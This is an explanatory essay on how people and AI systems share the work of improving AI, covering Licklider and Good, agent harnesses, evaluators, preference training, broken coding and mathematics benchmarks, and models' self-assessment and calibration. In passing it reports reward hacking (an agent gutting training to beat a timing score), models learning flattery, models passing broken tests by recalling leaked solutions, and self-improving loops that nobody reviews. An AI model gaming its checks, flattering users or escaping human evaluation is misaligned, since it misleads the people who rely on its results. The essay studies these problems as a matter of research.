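# How people and machines depend on each other before AI can improve itself

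## The period in which people and machines improve AI together

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good part of the work of building better AI systems, while people still decide what counts as better. The idea of such a partnership is much older than the practice. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. He took the word symbiosis from biology. A fig tree, for example, needs one particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect needs the tree for food.

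In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare cases that no program covered. Computers would turn the hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. He did not treat this split as permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and even the computers he had in mind would make elementary evaluations wherever there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis.

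Licklider based his case for the split on a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, which meant finding information, calculating, plotting, and teaching an assistant to plot. To compare six experimental results on how noise affects the understanding of speech, he spent several hours converting figures, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Once the figures were comparable, he needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider admitted that one man's record of himself is thin evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, though, machines could take over most of the hours in research and leave most of the decisions to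 people.

Licklider based his estimate of how long this period would last on a forecast by a study group working on Air Force research. The group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500, a range that has held up better than the 1980 date.

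Five years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described what might end such a period. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

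Good's argument depends mostly on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Such a machine would also be better at choosing problems and judging results, so his chain of improvements begins only after the period in which people and machines improve AI together. The argument doesn't cover a machine that is better than people at some parts of design and worse at others. It also doesn't establish how fast the chain would proceed, which could be slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He saw the strengths of people and the machines of his own day much as Licklider did. In a remark included in organism.earth's collection of quotations from him, Good said that machines have the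 advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of the systems that now take part in AI research are language models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values called weights. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by giving the model an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The weights store what the model has learned, but people cannot read them the way they read ordinary code.

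*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" only for a model that runs in a loop with tools, so a model that answers a question and stops is not an agent. The agent reads the state of its files or the output of a tool, chooses an action such as running a program, observes the result, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible: the standing instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that controls the loop.

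Anyone who wants a better system can therefore change either the weights or the harness. Changing the weights requires more training, while changing the harness may mean rewriting one sentence of the instructions. Because a harness consists of ordinary text and code, both a person and the agent can edit it.

### The improvement loop

The improvement loop has the same five steps wherever the change is made. To see who does what, suppose a team wants to speed up the program that trains its models, which takes ten hours per run.

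1. **Choosing a goal.** The team decides that it wants the same quality of model in less time. People also settle how much extra error they would tolerate in exchange for the saving.
2. **Proposing a change.** An agent reads the program and finds that the processor sits idle while each batch of data comes off the disk. It proposes loading the next batch in advance.
3. **Carrying it out.** The agent edits the code and starts a run.
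4. **Judging the result.** A test script times the run and compares the new model's error with the old one's. A person wrote this script, and the agent has no permission to edit it. The run takes seven hours and the error is the same.
5. **Keeping or dropping the change.** The agent keeps the edit because it passed. Later a person decides whether the whole team should switch to the new program.

In the next round, the agent makes the program calculate with less precise numbers. The run time falls to five hours, but the error rises past the limit. The script rejects the change, so the agent restores the earlier version and tries something else.

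Researchers already give agents tasks very close to this one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, lists a task in which the agent must make a script for finetuning (further training an existing model on new examples) run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. The score is the logarithm of the time the new script takes to finetune a model on 1,000 examples, so halving the time changes the score by the same amount whether it falls from ten minutes to five or from two to one.

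That task belongs to RE-Bench, a collection of tasks that Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) used to test Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Each task gave the agent a goal, a limited computing budget and some partly written code. The agent then worked without help in a sealed-off environment, repeatedly editing the code and rerunning the evaluation. No person had to propose, make or score changes during the run.

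People's contribution to such a run is easy to overlook because they make it beforehand. The running time in the METR score, for example, covers only half of the instruction. An agent that made the script skip most of its training steps would do very well on time but ruin the model, so somebody has to anticipate this and add a check on behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score's designers wanted to measure. A well-designed check matters more when fewer people watch the individual changes.

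The evaluator is whatever scores the result. It may be a person, a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second model trained to predict human ratings, or a model simply asked to judge the result. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, and the evaluator determines what counts as "better".

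Some evaluators are more trustworthy than others. A verifier checks a result by a fixed procedure. The strictest kind is a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. A test suite is also a verifier, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out. A judge is a model that scores an answer, with no guarantee that the score is right. Chen and colleagues rank these signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked signals. That would explain why so much of the progress has been in code and mathematics, where results are easy to check.

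### Bounded and recursive self-improvement

Now suppose the ten-hour program trains the agent's own successor. In the simplest version, the agent makes the program faster, the test script confirms it, and the process stops there. This is bounded self-improvement, in which a system improves itself against an evaluator it cannot change. Chen and colleagues call such a process convergent. The agent can gain nothing more once the program is as fast as the test can reward.

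The process becomes recursive when each round of improvement makes the system better at improving itself. If a run takes five hours instead of ten, the team can try twice as many ideas in a week. If one of those ideas produces a successor that is better at finding ideas, the gain leads to further gains, as in Good's argument. In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement also happens without human involvement.

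Chen and colleagues distinguish open-ended recursive systems by their evaluator. Such a system changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement along with itself, and it has no fixed outside anchor. This criterion is stricter than asking whether the gains compound. For example, an agent that speeds up the training of one successor after another, as measured by a timing test that people control, gets better at improving but still cannot redefine improvement. This matters in practice because people who control the test can notice when the system has gone wrong by their standards, while a system that rewrites its own test may keep reporting progress even after it has gone wrong.

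How closely people supervise the loop is a separate matter. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees, according to who validates a change:

- **A person reviews each change** ("human-in-the-loop"). A colleague reads the agent's edit to the data loading before it enters the program.
- **A person audits outcomes** ("human-on-the-loop"). The agent tries forty edits overnight, the test script accepts six of them, and in the morning the team looks over the results and decides what to put into use.
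- **Nobody reviews** ("closed loop"). The system makes the edits, validates them and applies them to the program that the team relies on.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe bounded self-improvement in which a person audits the outcomes. Closed loops are rare, and Chen and colleagues find the fewest cases among systems that rewrite their own definition of "better", where the consequences would be greatest. The count is a rough guide because it comes from a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026, almost three quarters of them from 2026 alone, and one annotator classified them. A more serious limit is that the sample includes the leading AI companies' work only where they have published it, so the most advanced work is the most likely to be missing.

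### What each side needs from the other

People already depend on machines for work well beyond the plotting and calculating that Licklider hoped to hand over. Chen and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. They describe human effort as moving from the task itself to the conditions under which an agent may improve at it, such as the goal, the check and the rule for stopping.

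Machines depend on people for judgement. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard wrote that current systems still relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as genuine progress. He also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who placed the field at the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Of the three tasks Béchard listed, people's role in designing experiments looks the least secure. By July 2026, Chen and colleagues had counted 139 papers on automated research, a category that covers systems that propose hypotheses and run the experiments themselves.

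The other two items are harder to hand over, for different reasons. Deciding whether a change counts as progress is a problem of checking, and better verifiers could do more of it. Setting goals comes before any checking. In the example, the test script can show that the training program runs in seven hours, but not whether the team should have spent the week on speed, better data or another project. Chen and colleagues likewise divide the choice of research direction into a verification problem and a prior problem of deciding what deserves evaluation. Their ranking of evaluators applies only to the verification problem.

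The two dependences can also change at different rates. Machines may take over more of the work while still needing as much human judgement as before, which leaves a few people to judge far more output than they could have produced or even read. If machines also learn to judge well, they need less human judgement, and the system approaches the crossover, after which it improves mainly through its own work.

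## Where human judgement enters the making of a model

A developer makes a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It then trains on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks that a program can score. Finally, the developer tests whether it is better than the previous model. People make decisions at every stage, and they have begun to hand some of these decisions to models.

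### Choosing the text

Most training text comes from the web, and much of the web is junk. Engineers used to filter it with handwritten rules that dropped near-duplicates and pages with profanity or too few sentences. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that such rules take a lot of expertise to design and cannot adapt to what a particular model still lacks.

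Models now do much of the filtering. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, a Llama 3 model rated pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings then scored the documents. According to Yang and colleagues, the filtered text improved results by 12 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and by 24 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Craw4LLM, another system, chooses which pages to download. It reached over 95 per cent of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21 per cent of the addresses.

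People chose educational value as the quality to look for and exam questions as the evidence that the filter worked, though nobody had to read all those pages. If they had chosen something else, such as natural conversation, the filter would have kept different pages. Yang and colleagues find that developers have hardly begun to use models to select books, where people must also decide what copyright allows.

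### Demonstrations and preferences

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it on demonstrations, each consisting of a request and a good answer written by a person. The training program adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The writer decides everything about the answer, including its length, its tone and whether to refuse. Writing demonstrations is slow, and a model that only imitates them is unlikely to do better than the people who wrote them.

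Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing one. In preference training, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads answers A and B to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(rA−rB)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 per cent of raters would pick A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent.

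If the next rater picks A, the training program widens the gap between the scores a little, because the prediction was already mostly right. If the rater picks B, the program narrows the gap with a push nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). Over many comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best fit the raters' choices.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores can show which of two answers people would prefer, but not whether either is good. The formula also leaves out the raters' reasons for disagreeing. The 27 raters who chose B may have been careless, or they may have been the only ones to notice a mistake in A, but the reward model learns the same difference of 1 in both cases. Developers therefore determine much of the model's behaviour when they choose the raters and write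 their instructions.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model can score millions of answers without a rater, but it has learned what raters chose, which may differ from what was correct. *Feeding the machine*, a feature about the companies that supply such ratings, describes preferences as a crude signal. Models learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point more easily than they learn to check facts against reliable sources. Hiring experts as raters often only makes the answers sound more expert. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that as training pushes harder to raise a learned score, the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls.

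People can give more detailed feedback by marking each step of a solution instead of comparing whole answers. Chen and colleagues report that marking each step works better than judging only the final answer, and that the original labels took a lot of human effort.

### Tasks, checkers and rubrics

For some tasks a program can take the rater's place. The developer gives the model a problem, lets it make, say, sixteen attempts, and runs a checker on each, without anyone reading them. If four attempts pass, the training program makes the model more likely to produce answers like those four and less likely to produce answers like the other twelve.

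This method can multiply a small human contribution about a thousandfold. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker.

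People still choose the tasks and write or approve the checker. Silver and Sutton quote researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said that instead of teaching their model how to solve problems, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". The researchers still had to decide which incentives were right.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a test rather than a training set, shows the same division of labour very clearly. An AI system must prove or disprove open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each proof without human judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a mathematician chose the 68 conjectures from 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 3 per cent, or about two of the 68.

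In programming, the checker is often a set of tests that somebody wrote for another purpose. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, began with problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change the project eventually adopted. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass before and after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The model is given the report and the old code but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them. The people who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to think about other ways of solving the problem.

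Much expert work has no such checker. For a legal memo or a piece of medical advice, developers can ask an expert to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, which might give three points for the correct filing deadline and take away five for an invented court case. A person or a judge model then applies the rubric. In GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. Even mathematics needs human graders when the proofs are in ordinary language. Scientific American reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems for a contest called First Proof. That was quick for a field where reviewing a proof typically takes half a year or more.

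Models have started to write tasks and rubrics as well. Chen and colleagues describe training in which a model proposes problems and then solves them, sometimes without any human-written tasks to start from. They also cite work in which model-written rubrics are closing the gap with expert-written ones. Models can now write plenty of tasks, but they tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn a reward for proposing them, and then run out of new things to learn from solving them. Someone has to notice this and change the rule for rewarding proposed problems.

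### How much expert labour laboratories buy

AI companies seem to be buying much more expert labour than before, which suggests that models are not yet replacing experts in this work. Mercor, a three-year-old company that finds contractors to train and test models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent of that first-half revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to financial documents seen by Weinberg and Hornstein (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

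Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, according to a Chinese account of the same documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That works out at about $400 million in six months. *Feeding the machine* gives reported single-year revenues of more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for Scale, two of Mercor's competitors.

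Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. His company sells that knowledge, and he made the claim while announcing an investment that valued it at $20 billion. The revenue figures fit his claim, but they would also fit if Mercor were taking customers from its rivals, or if total AI spending were growing while the share spent on expert labour shrank.

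Mercor is preparing for a different mix of work. It spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments in which agents learn by carrying out tasks. Some researchers think such environments could replace some human feedback. An expert who helps build an environment once may replace thousands of ratings. Experts could therefore move from scoring answers to designing tasks and checks, and total spending on their work could still rise.

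### Faults in the yardsticks

Developers judge whether a new model is better largely by its benchmark scores. In 2026, the owners and users of three prominent benchmarks checked them for faults and found far more than a careful reader of the scores would have guessed.

SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of the SWE-bench benchmark. To make it, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 original problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4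 per cent of these problems.

The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one problem had tests for three bugs but a description of only one.

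The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. About 82 of those were faulty, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. Those faults alone would make it hard for a model using only the information in the tasks to score much above 84 per cent. Some models had outside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which it had recalled from the project's release notes. Engineers found the faulty tests, and models helped to find the leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or of their human-written fixes.

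OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Then it audited that benchmark too. This time an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of all public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their count was 249, or 34.1 per cent. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An outsider who audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable cases at 15 to 24 per cent, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post.

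Given these shares, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score between 66 and 73 per cent. The reported pass rate of 80.3 per cent is higher, so the best models must have passed a fair number of broken tasks. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete solutions. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, which is why the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes.

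Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, but many still contained errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, with 135 corrections and 12 removals, leaving 338 problems. The share rose after the human review, so people may have found errors that the models missed, although the later figure may also include less serious ones. Ownership is also a concern, because OpenAI, whose models FrontierMath measures, commissioned 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the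 Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses.

For SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, models found the suspect items and people decided which were faulty. OpenAI notes that better models have made such faults easier to find. These faults affect more than rankings, because developers use the same kinds of tests in training, where a test that rejects correct solutions steers the model away from them.

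### Learning from consequences

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton think that developers rely far too much on human judgement. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert approves or rejects an agent's action before anyone has seen how it turns out. An agent that learns this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates, and they think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. They imagine an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which would have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

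One proposal is to take rewards from measured results. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from its student's exam results, and a materials-design agent from the strength of the materials it designs. The best evidence offered for this is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

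In chess and Go, however, winning is the whole goal, and the rules define it completely. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. Basing a reward on real results does not guarantee that it is a good one, either. Coding tests check a result directly by running the program, yet the SWE-bench audits found many tests that failed correct programs. The ceiling set by human raters is probably also less rigid than Silver and Sutton suggest. A rater can often recognise a better answer than she could have written, although this does not help when she cannot follow the answer.

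The usual reply is that someone must still choose which consequences count. Silver and Sutton largely accept this. In the design they sketch, a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts how it combines these measurements. They expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning without people. Their plan therefore needs far fewer human judgements than preference training, but each one determines much more of what the agent learns.

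Having users judge a model's answer after they have tried it is an improvement, because someone who has eaten a cake knows more about it than an expert who has only read the recipe. But a flattering model is also good at satisfying users, and a user may be pleased with a fitness plan that is slowly injuring her knees.

Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error as problems appear, and they admit that this doesn't guarantee a perfect result. Others doubt that the corrections would keep up. In the comments on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, one person predicts that developers will patch reward hacking well enough for every case they test, but that the patches will eventually fail. Another asks what happens if an agent's circumstances change faster than people can edit its reward.

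Chen and colleagues describe a failure that would be even harder to catch. A system with an accurate evaluator can keep improving its scores after the objective has stopped being worth pursuing, and none of its own measurements will reveal this. Suppose the language pupil has moved to Madrid and now needs to chat with her neighbours, while the tutor still learns from her exam results. Her marks may keep rising for months, and the tutor will have no reason to change until she tells it that she no longer cares about the exam.

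## How well models judge their own answers

A model that could reliably judge its own answers would spare people much of the rating, grading and test-writing that its training now requires. This requires at least four abilities: finding an error in an answer, correcting it, estimating how likely the answer is to be right, and predicting success before starting. A model may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may detect that a sum is wrong but replace it with another wrong sum, or it may solve most problems but fail to identify the ones it got wrong.

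### Finding and correcting errors

In 2023, researchers introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. They reported that this improved the answers. The same year, Huang and colleagues found that models mostly could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse.

A model can lower its score by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 answers right and then reviews all of them. If it spoils 10 per cent of the right answers and corrects 10 per cent of the wrong ones, it loses six and gains four, ending with 58. To improve its score, it must correct wrong answers at more than one and a half times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A model that starts with 90 right must correct them at more than nine times that rate, so more accurate models have less to gain from reviewing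 everything.

How much self-correction helps also depends on what the model is checking. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found unaided self-correction still somewhat useful for explicit requirements, such as a word limit, but less useful for open-ended reasoning. They also describe a study of nine models translating literature in seven language pairs, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original.

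A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui calls the shortfall on errors in the model's reply a blind spot. If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28 per cent when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open-source models without training in long reasoning.

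However, Tsui had planted these errors. When models saw their own real errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may well have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the blind spot probably explains only a small part of the errors that models leave in their work.

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five ordinary collections of training examples, the median example contains no correcting words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. People who write demonstrations usually leave out their false starts, so their examples contain very few corrections for a model to learn from.

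Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The models do much of their correcting at this stage, so a separate round of revision has less left to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares unaided, externally assisted and trained self-correction. It reports that these methods raise accuracy in general, but that with reasoning models they add little and take much more time.

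Faults are much harder to find in software than in a sum. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. Another copy of the same model then inspected each fix, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT's average estimate was 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its fixes passed. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude.

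The benchmark may account for some of the difference. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, so some of the rejected fixes may have been correct. Even if every broken task rejected a correct fix, and the true success rates were 30 points higher, GPT would have overestimated its success by 8 points, Claude by 4 and Gemini by 25. The real overestimates must be larger, because some of the broken tests are too lax and accept bad fixes.

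The estimates also did little to separate good fixes from bad ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The reviewers' scores were 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, though faulty tests would also pull these figures towards 0.5.

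Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking them whether the fix was correct. Claude's score rose to 0.64 and Gemini's to 0.57, while GPT's fell to 0.55. With only 100 tasks, none of these changes is statistically significant. One case shows how the instruction can help. A plausible one-line fix failed, though an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would leave out the new field anyway, and gave the fix a 25 per cent chance.

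### Stating confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. The Brier score measures calibration and knowledge together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a model that overstates its confidence gets a worse score.

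ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions were unanswerable for anyone who had not been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model that guesses among the four options and states 25 per cent every time can expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). A single volunteer is a weak baseline for human ability. Still, five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, including the recent but small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

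Training in long reasoning seems to help models judge their own answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, against 0.48 for the other models. The two groups differ in many other ways, so comparing GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort is a cleaner test. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but more effort brought no further gain (0.121).

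Overconfidence also grows as questions get harder, because models lower their stated confidence too little. Good calibration on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on hard ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a simple quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 per cent and got 97.1 per cent right. Claude Fable 5 got the same share right but stated 89.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 per cent and got 84.3 per cent right. On financial questions that required evidence from several documents, Sánchez writes, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. He tested only 34 chart questions and 41 document questions, and he works for a company, Toryx, so the exact differences between models deserve little weight.

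### Predicting success

Someone about to hand a task to an agent needs an estimate of its chance of success before the work begins. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report perhaps the hardest test of such estimates so far. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model was told to choose conjectures it had at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving, and to state its chance for each. The researchers removed those that were already solved or had faulty wording, which left 87. The stated chances implied that the model would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

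| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are much too high, but the conjectures it rated higher were more likely to be solved (AUROC 0.714). It solved 24 per cent of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and 7 per cent of the rest. A mathematician could therefore use the list to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success. The model often gave high estimates to problems for which it had found a promising first step and treated that step as nearly a proof. The selection method also exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because the model chose the conjectures by its own estimates, so those it overrated were the most likely to be included.

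A model might make up for bad forecasts by learning from its failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They picked the tasks so that a model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50 per cent after seeing its failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. The models chose more or less rationally given their own estimates, so most of the lost profit came from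 errors in those estimates.

Models do not reliably get better at predicting whether they will succeed once they have started a task. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step of a software task, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident, with its average estimate of success falling from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through a task to 17 per cent at three quarters. The estimate fell by an average of 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in those that failed, so a falling estimate was not a sign of failure.

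These experiments used different models, tasks and judges. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate copy. When Tsui planted errors, models were more critical of text that did not appear as their own, which suggests that the choice of judge could matter.

Small models predict their own success less accurately than large ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares predictions that models made before starting tasks on a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the errors grew to 15 and 41 points.

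### The generation–verification gap

A badly calibrated judge can still be useful for choosing among answers. A model can write many answers to the same problem, score them all and keep the best. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting gain the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of the answers kept minus the average quality of all the answers.

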